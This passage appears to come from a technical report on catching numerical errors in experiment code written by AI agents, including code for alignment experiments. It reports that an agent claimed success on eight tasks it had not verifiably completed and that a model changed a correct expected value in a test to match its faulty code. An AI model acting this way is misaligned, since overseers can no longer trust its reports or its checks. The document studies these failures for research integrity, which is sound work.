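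In the earlier example with 200 experiments, the faults arose separately. Suppose instead that all 200 experiments depend on one routine, which has a 5% chance of being faulty, and that the checks have a 60% chance of catching the fault. The average number of wrong experiments is again four, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Separate faults | One shared routine |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong experiments | 4 | 4 |
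| Chance that none is wrong | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance that all 200 are wrong | practically 0 | 2% |

If the faults are separate, a few of the 200 results will almost certainly be wrong, but the other experiments will usually contradict them. If the experiments share a routine, there is a 2% chance that a fault in it affects all the results and a 98% chance that it affects none. If all the results are affected, they may still agree closely, and running more experiments with the same routine won't reveal the fault.

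But shared code also has advantages. Five independent checks that each have a 60% chance of catching the fault would all miss it only about 1% of the time, and one repair would correct all 200 experiments. Some shared errors also cancel. If a faulty scorer adds two points to every result, the difference between a new method and the baseline is still correct. The difference is wrong only if the error depends on the method, for example if one method produces longer answers and the scorer loses precision on long sums.

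The danger for a safety assessment is counting shared evidence several times. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all seem to show that a model isn't scheming but rest on the same assumption. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. If all ten repeat one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. A shared numerical routine can have the same effect as a shared assumption, and it may be harder to notice because papers rarely describe such routines.

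### How much a machine could check

Numerical errors may be the easiest of these errors to catch. A program can repeat a calculation at higher precision, compare it with a slow but simple version, or test a property that must always hold. These checks don't require judging whether a model is honest, and a program can apply them consistently across 1,601 submissions. Deng and colleagues used all three approaches in their hidden tests. For one change, they recalculated the result in fp64 with plain loops. For another, they checked that a measure of the difference between two distributions was zero when the distributions were identical.

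Automatic checks of research output have also done well in a small trial. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules to an agent's code and numbers, then has a second model audit them. The trial covered 16 research projects, seven of them defective. The rules alone blocked five of the seven, and the rules and model together caught all seven without rejecting a sound project. With so few defective projects, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of only about 65%. The defects included faulty claims as well as faulty code.

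This reply to the pessimistic argument is largely right about rounding, overflow and cancellation in a known calculation. It is weaker for the errors that Deng and colleagues found. Higher precision alone would not have exposed any of the 24 faulty submissions, because they all used a wrong algorithm. An independent version of the calculation could expose them, as long as its writer doesn't make the same mistake.

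Compute also limits which results can be rechecked at high precision. Repeating a softmax in fp64 takes little, but repeating a long training run may not be practical. Even correct numbers don't settle questions of judgment. A program can confirm that a model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test questions, but not that the questions measure the kind of deception that matters.

### Audits of agent-written research

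No published audit has measured how often agents make numerical errors in alignment experiments. Audits of agents' research have mostly looked for other problems. The closest evidence is Deng and colleagues' count of 24 wrong submissions out of 180, but it concerns the software that such experiments run on.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 96 agent-written research reports with their code and found mismatches in 28. The most common problem, in ten cases, was code that differed substantially from the method described. In another seven, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning. The audit had no category for overflow, cancellation or low precision.

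The team reproduced the reported numbers of 33 projects by rerunning the code, but eight of the 33 were among those with a mismatch. Rerunning the code would be an even weaker test for numerical errors, because unstable code usually returns the same wrong number, or nearly the same, when run twice on the same data.

The team's automatic auditor found 23 of the 28 mismatches. Its published accuracy implies that it also raised 16 false alarms, so about 59% of its alarms were correct.

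Other studies group numerical errors with different kinds of faults. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce physics papers, lists numerical mistakes together with conceptual and architectural ones. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) puts bugs that corrupt results under "unsound implementation", along with missing normalisation and wrongly extracted answers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) checks for invented results, experiments too small to support a conclusion and departures from the plan.

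These audits show that the written report is a poor guide to the code. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), one study found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven agent-written manuscripts. In another, auditors had to judge whether the work was flawed. Those who saw only the paper were right in 53.7% of cases, little better than guessing. With the code and other records, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

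Agents' own reports are no more dependable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks but had completed none in a way that could be verified. Peer review also offers limited protection. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed, and the fourth passed both human and AI review at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. A reviewer who reads only the paper has almost no chance of noticing a numerical error in the code, such as a sum that stops growing at 2,048.

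## Checks for experimental code written by models

Numerical checks run alongside the code, so they can find errors that a reader of the paper cannot see. The checks below are ordered roughly by the effort they take, from a single line that stops the program at a NaN to a machine-checked proof.

### Non-finite values and invariants

A program can check every number for infinity and NaN in one pass through the data. An error limit also catches NaNs if the program continues only when the error is at most 0.01, but not if it stops only when the error is greater than 0.01, because both comparisons are false for NaN. The check for non-finite values should run after each stage of a calculation, since dividing a finite number by infinity gives 0, which a later check would miss. Shah and Shrestha noticed an overflowing exponential in one of their GPU kernels because it produced a NaN that no later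 step replaced.

Most false alarms from a test for non-finite values come from legitimate infinities, such as the −∞ that fills unused positions in a softmax row. The test misses every wrong number that is finite. For example, an fp16 softmax can return 0 and 0 for two scores of 11, when the correct output is 0.5 for each.

An invariant is a property that every correct output has. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 would catch the error in that softmax. Other invariants compare two runs. Adding 100 to every score should leave softmax probabilities unchanged, but in fp32 the plain formula then overflows and returns NaN. Neither check needs a reference answer, but a wrong program can still pass. For example, a softmax that doubles every score by mistake still returns probabilities that add up to 1. In NumPy, checking that Wald samples were positive caught only the worst errors.

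### Controls with a known answer

A researcher who measures how retraining changes a model can first run the scoring code on two copies of the same model, where the difference should be 0. The researcher should also run the code on made-up scores with a known non-zero difference and check that it reports that difference. The second check is needed because code that has lost all its precision may return 0 every time, which would pass the first.

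Tests also need controls, such as code known to be wrong. Shah and Shrestha keep 19 deliberately broken kernels with their verifier, including one that returns its input unchanged, one that keeps its running total in fp16, and one that works at only one shape. An automatic test confirms that the verifier rejects all 19 and accepts the correct reference. This result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 15% on similar faults, and the verifier's designers knew these faults in advance.

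They also added errors of increasing size to correct results to see where each test began to fail. In the test that reorders a sum, correct kernels had a relative error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the smallest error they counted as a real fault was 2.4 × 10⁻³. The threshold, 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, lies between the two with a wide margin on each side. In another summation test, the smallest real fault is only 1.2 times the threshold.

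The team ran known-good kernels and found that one of its own kernels did not check that its inputs had the same number of channels. The team added that check to both the kernel and its reference, after which the shape test no longer applied to the kernel. The shape test applied to only one of the seven known-good kernels, so their passing is weak evidence about how often the test raises false alarms.

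### Extreme and boundary inputs

A basic set of difficult inputs includes zeros, equal values, very large and very small numbers, a list with one element and a list whose length is not a power of two. These small cases take little compute, but the test needs a reference implementation that handles them correctly. The test should also check that NaNs and infinities appear in the same positions as in the reference output. One of Sarkar's tests rejected nearly all correct kernels because it treated every NaN as a failure.

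A program can also search for inputs that cause large floating-point errors. *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called MGDE that does this by solving an equation. For example, f(x) = sin(x) − 0.4 loses the most digits where sin(x) is close to 0.4, so MGDE solves f(x) = 0 using Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x). Starting from x = 1, the next values are 0.183, 0.405 and 0.4115. At x = 0.411516846067, the relative error in fp64 is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, hundreds of billions of times the unit roundoff.

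The tool MGDE found 89 faulty operations in 44 of 88 functions from the GNU Scientific Library. An earlier tool, FPCC, found 48 in 29 functions and took about six times as long. Some of the 89 may not matter in practice, because many of these functions, including the sine, pass through zero, where a tiny absolute error is a large relative error.

An error at one step can become negligible in later steps. Near x = π, the computed sine can have a relative error of 0.2%, but sin(x) − 0.4 is still accurate to about sixteen digits. MGDE filters out such cases by perturbing the suspect operation and checking whether the final result changes. Of the inputs it reported, 97.8% caused a final relative error above 0.1%.

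### Rerunning at higher precision

Running the same code in fp64, or in a 128-bit format if it already uses fp64, exposes most rounding, overflow and cancellation errors. It does not expose a wrong algorithm, because the same mistake is in both runs. Higher precision can also take much more time or compute. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, a language model took 13 times as long per token in fp32 as in bf16. *OFP-Repair* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 128-bit arithmetic takes about 100 times as much compute as fp64.

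Changing the format can also change what the code computes. Tan, Chen and colleagues give an example from a standard C library, which rounds x to a whole number by calculating

(x + 6,755,399,441,055,744) − 6,755,399,441,055,744.

Rerunning code at higher precision can give a wrong result if the code relies on fp64 rounding. For example, some code rounds x to an integer by adding and then subtracting a large constant such as 1.5 × 2^52. Neighbouring fp64 numbers of that size are 1 apart, so the addition rounds away the fraction. With more significant bits, the addition keeps the fraction, and the code wrongly returns x unchanged. Machine-learning code has a simpler version of this problem. If a line explicitly converts a value to bf16, that conversion remains even when the rest of the program is set to fp64.

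The error between the two runs should be measured relative to the size of the output. Dividing the largest error by the largest correct entry gives 100% for an all-zero softmax, however small the probabilities are, so this measure avoids the main weakness of KernelBench's fixed tolerance. But it can miss errors in small entries. If the correct probabilities include 0.9 and 0.000001, returning 0 for the small one gives an error of only about 0.0001% when the other entries are correct. An experiment about rare answers should instead measure the error in each entry it uses relative to that entry's correct value.

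If the rerun reveals an error, the condition number shows whether a better formula could remove it. OFP-Repair estimates this number for the whole function by changing the input slightly. One example is sin(x + h) − sin(x) with x = 2.13 and h = 10⁻⁶. The subtraction magnifies relative errors in the two sines by a factor of about 1.6 million. (The paper gives 9.0 × 10⁹, which doesn't fit its own formula.) But the function as a whole magnifies a relative error in x by a factor of only 3.4, so the problem is well-conditioned. Replacing the subtraction with a series, h cos(x) − ½h² sin(x) − …, reduces the error from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ without extra precision. For a bug in SciPy, the condition numbers for the two inputs were about 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10⁵. The developers had tried to rearrange that calculation before eventually finding that it needed higher precision.

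### Deriving a tolerance from rounding

For a sum, the tolerance can come from the way rounding errors accumulate. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of n terms. Each addition has a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff. No partial sum is larger than S, apart from a tiny rounding correction, so each addition contributes an error of at most about uS. The n − 1 additions together give the worst-case bound

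|error| ≤ (n − 1)uS.

The error reaches this bound only if every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add up instead. Each has a standard deviation of at most uS, so the standard deviation of the total is at most

√(n − 1) · uS.

Shah and Shrestha use a similar formula with a safety margin, 4ε√n times the scale of the data. For 4,096 terms in fp32, this gives their threshold of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ if ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger fp32 number, which is 2u. The table compares the three tolerances for a sum of 4,096 terms, as fractions of S.

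| Format of the running total | Worst case, nu | Random errors, √n · u | With margin, 4ε√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| fp32 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| fp16 | 200% | 3.1% | 25% |
| bf16 | 1,600% | 25% | 200% |

In *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, Hallman (2021) calls worst-case bounds "entirely uninformative" for moderately large problems in fp16 and bf16. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) found that probabilistic bounds were typically about 100 times tighter.

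The objection to the √n rule is that rounding is not random. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) acknowledges this but still derives √n bounds. According to Hallman, such bounds always hold for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, but are only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding.

The rule's failure can help a test catch errors. If a program counts 10,000 ones in fp16, the total stalls at 2,048, an error of 80%. That total would pass a test that used the worst-case tolerance of 488%, but it would fail one that used the 39% tolerance, which includes Shah and Shrestha's margin.

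A kernel that keeps its total in fp32 and stores only the result in bf16 needs the fp32 tolerance plus one bf16 rounding, which is about 0.4% of the result. A tolerance can be derived this way even for an operation that nobody has run before, whereas Sarkar's tolerances were fitted to runs of correct kernels. If the derived tolerance is larger than the effect an experiment is meant to detect, researchers can tell in advance that the experiment needs a wider format.

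### Convergence tests for solvers

A solver for a differential equation should approach a fixed answer as its steps get shorter, and at a predictable rate. For y′ = −y with y(0) = 1, explicit Euler gives these values at t = 1:

| Step | Result | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.348678 | |
| 0.05 | 0.358486 | 0.009808 |
| 0.025 | 0.363232 | 0.004746 |

Explicit Euler is a first-order method, so halving the step should roughly halve the change. The ratio here is 2.07, which is close enough to the expected 2. A second-order method should give a ratio near 4. If it gives 2, the program probably has a mistake in a boundary condition or in one of its formulas. If the method is unstable, the changes grow as the step shrinks. When the steps get very short, rounding error makes the ratio unreliable.

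The test does not detect when a program solves the wrong equation. If the program solved y′ = −1.1y by mistake, the changes would still roughly halve with each refinement. The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving the grid spacing of an explicit diffusion solver in two dimensions gives four times as many cells and requires four times as many time steps, so each refinement takes 16 times as much computation.

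### Random perturbation of rounding

Perturbation tools, such as the compiler Verificarlo, estimate rounding error without a reference result by changing the rounding at random and comparing the results. Verrou does this without recompiling the program. The CADNA library replaces each number with three copies and rounds them differently.

The tools also differ in how they choose the rounding. CADNA rounds up or down with equal probability. Stochastic rounding favours the nearer neighbour in proportion to its closeness. Monte Carlo arithmetic, as *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* (2025) describes it, replaces a result z with

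z + 2^(e − t) ξ

before rounding, where e is the exponent of z, t is a chosen number of bits and ξ is a random number. That study, which concerns programs for aligning images, kept the cost down by perturbing only the outputs of mathematical functions such as exp and sin.

Chen (2026), in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators*, introduces noisefloat, which brings CADNA's approach to Python and GPUs. It estimates the number of reliable decimal digits from s runs as

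C = log₁₀(√s · |mean| / (t · σ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the runs and t now stands for a statistical factor, 4.30 for three runs at 95% confidence. Runs that return 0.5001, 0.5002 and 0.5003 give 3.3 digits.

Chen tried noisefloat on the determinant of an 11 × 11 Hilbert matrix, a standard ill-conditioned example, in fp32. The calculation produces a sequence of numbers called pivots. The first six had 6.5, 5.9, 4.6, 3.7, 2.2 and 0.6 reliable digits, and the rest had none, so the output shows where the calculation breaks down.

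Getting this information takes a lot of computing time. Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026) report in *Fuzzy PyTorch* that stable estimates typically take ten runs or more, and that Verrou slows each run of a deep-learning model by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Their own tool was 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, but it runs only on CPUs, and they had to recompile PyTorch and its linear-algebra libraries to use it. On the Hilbert example, noisefloat was 1,124 times slower than plain code in NumPy and 128 times slower in PyTorch. The PyTorch ratio is lower only because the plain PyTorch version was already 42 times slower than the NumPy one.

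Perturbation can also miss errors. For a matrix product, noisefloat slightly perturbs the inputs rather than the additions inside it, so it can miss a kernel that keeps its running total in fp16. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues left PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions unperturbed because perturbing them caused large errors. In their test of a speech classifier, the class probabilities agreed to only about four digits, but accuracy and similar scores agreed to about six because the final step, which picks the largest probability, hid the difference.

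Runs that agree can also share a bias, so their average is worth comparing with the result under ordinary rounding. For the harmonic series, the average under stochastic rounding stayed close to the fp64 answer, even for sums so long that the ordinary fp32 total stopped growing. The same comparison would reveal a count of correct answers that had stopped increasing in this way.

### Runtime checkers

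FPChecker and Herbgrind, the tools used to produce the InterFLOPBench labels, monitor a program while it runs. FPChecker can miss a gradual loss of digits or flag a harmless cancellation, whereas Herbgrind measures the error in the output, which is usually what an experimenter wants to know.

Taldir and colleagues had to change their code to work around gaps in FPChecker. They switched off fused multiply-add, rewrote "a is not equal to b" as "not (a equals b)", and added 0 to the results of library functions to give FPChecker an operation it could monitor. The last change doesn't expose underflow in e⁻ˣ in fp32 when x is 104 or more, because the function returns exactly 0 and adding 0 to that causes no underflow. If an agent runs FPChecker without these changes, the tool can report no errors in faulty code.

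### Certificates and proofs

Interval arithmetic, which Herbie uses for its reference values, rounds the lower bound of each number down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. In long calculations, the bounds can become too wide to be useful, even when the ordinary floating-point result is accurate. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as independent.

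Some results can be checked exactly, separately from the search that found them. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Earlier mathematicians had proved that any parameters satisfying certain inequalities give a valid bound, so the search for good parameters could use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and code improved by AlphaEvolve, even though AlphaEvolve had exploited numerical errors in other problems.

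The team then rounded the parameters to fractions and recalculated everything derived from them in exact rational arithmetic. Logarithms are usually irrational, so the team replaced each with a fraction on the safe side. The main inequality has the form

E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where E and M depend on the parameters and Ω is the claimed bound. On the right, the check could use 2.80736 for log₂ 7, which is slightly too large. If the inequality holds with that value, it also holds with the true one. Estimates on the left must be too small rather than too large.

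The exact check mattered because rounding error in fp32 could have been as large as the improvement in the bound. The search had nearly 7 million parameters, and for a plain fp32 sum of 7 million terms the √n rule gives a relative error of up to 0.00016, which was also the size of the improvement. In fp64 the rounding error would be far smaller, but a proof still needs a guarantee. Few machine-learning experiments can use this method, because a short list of inequalities can't certify a result such as a model becoming more honest.

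Proofs can also cover the arithmetic itself. In *FloatLib*, George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) built a floating-point library in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that each of the library's fast implementations matches its definition for every input, including NaN and infinity. They also proved that rounding to the nearest number is never off by more than half an ULP. They found no differences in over 102 million comparisons with a standard test suite.

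One of their examples shows why a proof about real numbers is not enough. In a format with 16 significant bits, take a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact value of ax + b is −2⁻¹⁸, and a fused multiply-add returns it. If the program rounds the product first, it gets 1, and the answer is 0. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a proof about the program has to specify where the program rounds.

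FloatLib performs its arithmetic in software, and for ordinary binary formats it can be slower than MPFR, an established high-precision library. Its theorems don't cover the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Language models can now write proofs in Lean, which should make such proofs less work to produce, but someone still has to decide what the program should compute and how much error is acceptable.

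### A difference that disappears in bf16

Suppose an experiment measures how much retraining reduces a model's log-probability of giving a deceptive answer. The true values are −10.003 before retraining and −10.013 after it, so the answer has become about 1% less likely. The program stores both values in bf16. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so both values round to −10 and the program reports no change. If the true values were −10.03 and −10.04, they would round to −10 and −10.0625, and the program would report a change about six times the true size.

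The subtraction is exact. George and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of Sterbenz's lemma, which states that subtracting two positive floating-point numbers causes no rounding error if neither is more than twice the other. The same holds for two negative numbers. The program lost the difference earlier, when it stored the log-probabilities in bf16. Converting to fp32 can't recover it, because the stored values are both −10 before the subtraction and the result is 0 after it.

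The program needs to compute the log-probabilities in fp32 and keep them there. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near 10 are only about a millionth apart. The model's scores also need enough precision, because an fp32 softmax can't recover digits already lost to rounding. Between 16 and 32, bf16 scores are 0.125 apart.

| Check | Catches the lost difference? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-finite values | No | All the numbers are finite |
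| Probabilities add up to 1 | Rarely | Rounding changes each of these probabilities by at most about 3%, and such errors partly cancel in the total |
| Same model compared with itself | No | The correct answer is 0 |
| Made-up pair that differs by 0.01 | Yes | The program returns 0 or 0.0625 |
| Inputs with log-probabilities near −0.1 | No | The gap there is only 0.0005 |
| Inputs with log-probabilities near −100, compared with a reference | Yes | The gap there is 0.5 |
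| fp64 rerun from the stored values | No | Both stored values are −10 |
| fp32 rerun of the whole model | Yes | The difference comes out close to 0.01 |
| Fixed tolerances of 0.01, as in KernelBench | No | The error of 0.01 is just under the limit of 0.0101 |
| Error relative to the true difference | Yes | The error is 100% |
| Random rounding of the subtraction only | Not with stochastic rounding | The subtraction is exact |
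| Interval arithmetic from the rounding step onward | Yes | The difference lies between −0.0625 and 0.0625, so even its sign is unknown |

Deriving a tolerance exposes the problem before the program runs. Each stored value can be off by 0.031, so the difference can be off by 0.0625, which is larger than the effect of 0.01. A convergence test doesn't apply because the program has no step size to refine.

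Perturbation works if the tool also randomises the conversion to bf16, but three runs may not be enough. With stochastic rounding, each run has a 76% chance of returning 0 for this pair. Three runs all return 0 about 45% of the time, and ten runs about 7%. Because noisefloat counts identical results as fully stable, it could give the wrong answer that rating if there are only a few runs.

Averaging over many prompts can partly correct for the rounding. If every prompt has a true difference of 0.01 and the values are spread evenly between bf16 numbers, the program returns 0 for 84% of prompts and 0.0625 for 16%, so the average is correct. But if the program counts the prompts on which the deceptive answer became less likely, it reports 16% instead of 100%. Ke and colleagues also found that values at some points in a model are not spread evenly, so even the average may be biased.

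### Who writes the checks

The model that wrote the experiment can add checks with little effort, but Hamdi and colleagues found that its tests may contain the same mistakes as its code. The model is more useful for suggesting invariants and awkward inputs than for deciding whether its code passes. For example, Maaz and colleagues' agent proposed the rule that exposed the NumPy bug but then misdiagnosed the cause.

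A different model that works from the task description without seeing the code is less likely to copy a mistake, and this arrangement worked well in the same study. Token use is moderate. Taldir and colleagues measured 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per sample for reasoning models, so reviewing all 1,130 InterFLOPBench samples takes about 6 to 11 million tokens.

False alarms are the larger problem. gpt-oss-120b was wrong in most of its disagreements with FPChecker, but the rest revealed gaps in the tool. A model can therefore be useful for auditing a checker even when it shouldn't make the final decision.

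Fixed tools are easier to audit than a model that checks kernels. Shah and Shrestha argue that a model's rate of wrong acceptances depends on the model and the kernel, so someone has to measure it separately, whereas anyone can rerun a fixed test and inspect its rule. Reruns can still differ slightly. In two full comparisons with KernelBench's test, the audit rejected 1,487 and 1,482 kernels that KernelBench accepted. The counts differed because some kernels give varying output and KernelBench's inputs are random. The team's own copy of KernelBench's test also disagreed with the original on 15 of 1,030 kernels. A fixed tool also applies its rules where they don't fit, so the team judged some of the disputed cases to be out of scope.

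People are best placed to decide how large an error would change the conclusion and to settle disputed cases, but they are too slow to check everything. At an hour per case, reviewing all 1,487 disputed kernels would take one person about nine months. In a practical arrangement, models propose checks, fixed tools run them, and a person sets the tolerances before seeing any results. The agent that wrote the experiment should not be able to change those tolerances, since one model in Hamdi and colleagues' study replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty code.

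Checks that need little compute can run on every experiment, but reruns at higher precision have to be limited. If agents run 200 experiments and fp32 takes 13 times as long as bf16, rescoring everything in fp32 takes as long as 2,600 ordinary scoring runs. Rescoring 20 experiments on a random 5% of the test questions takes only as long as 13 runs. Half of the 20 could be the experiments with the best results and half a random selection, because a numerical error can also make a good method look bad. With 500 questions, the 5% sample contains 25, which is enough to expose a fault that affects every answer, but a fault that affects only five of the 500 answers has about a 23% chance of appearing in the sample.
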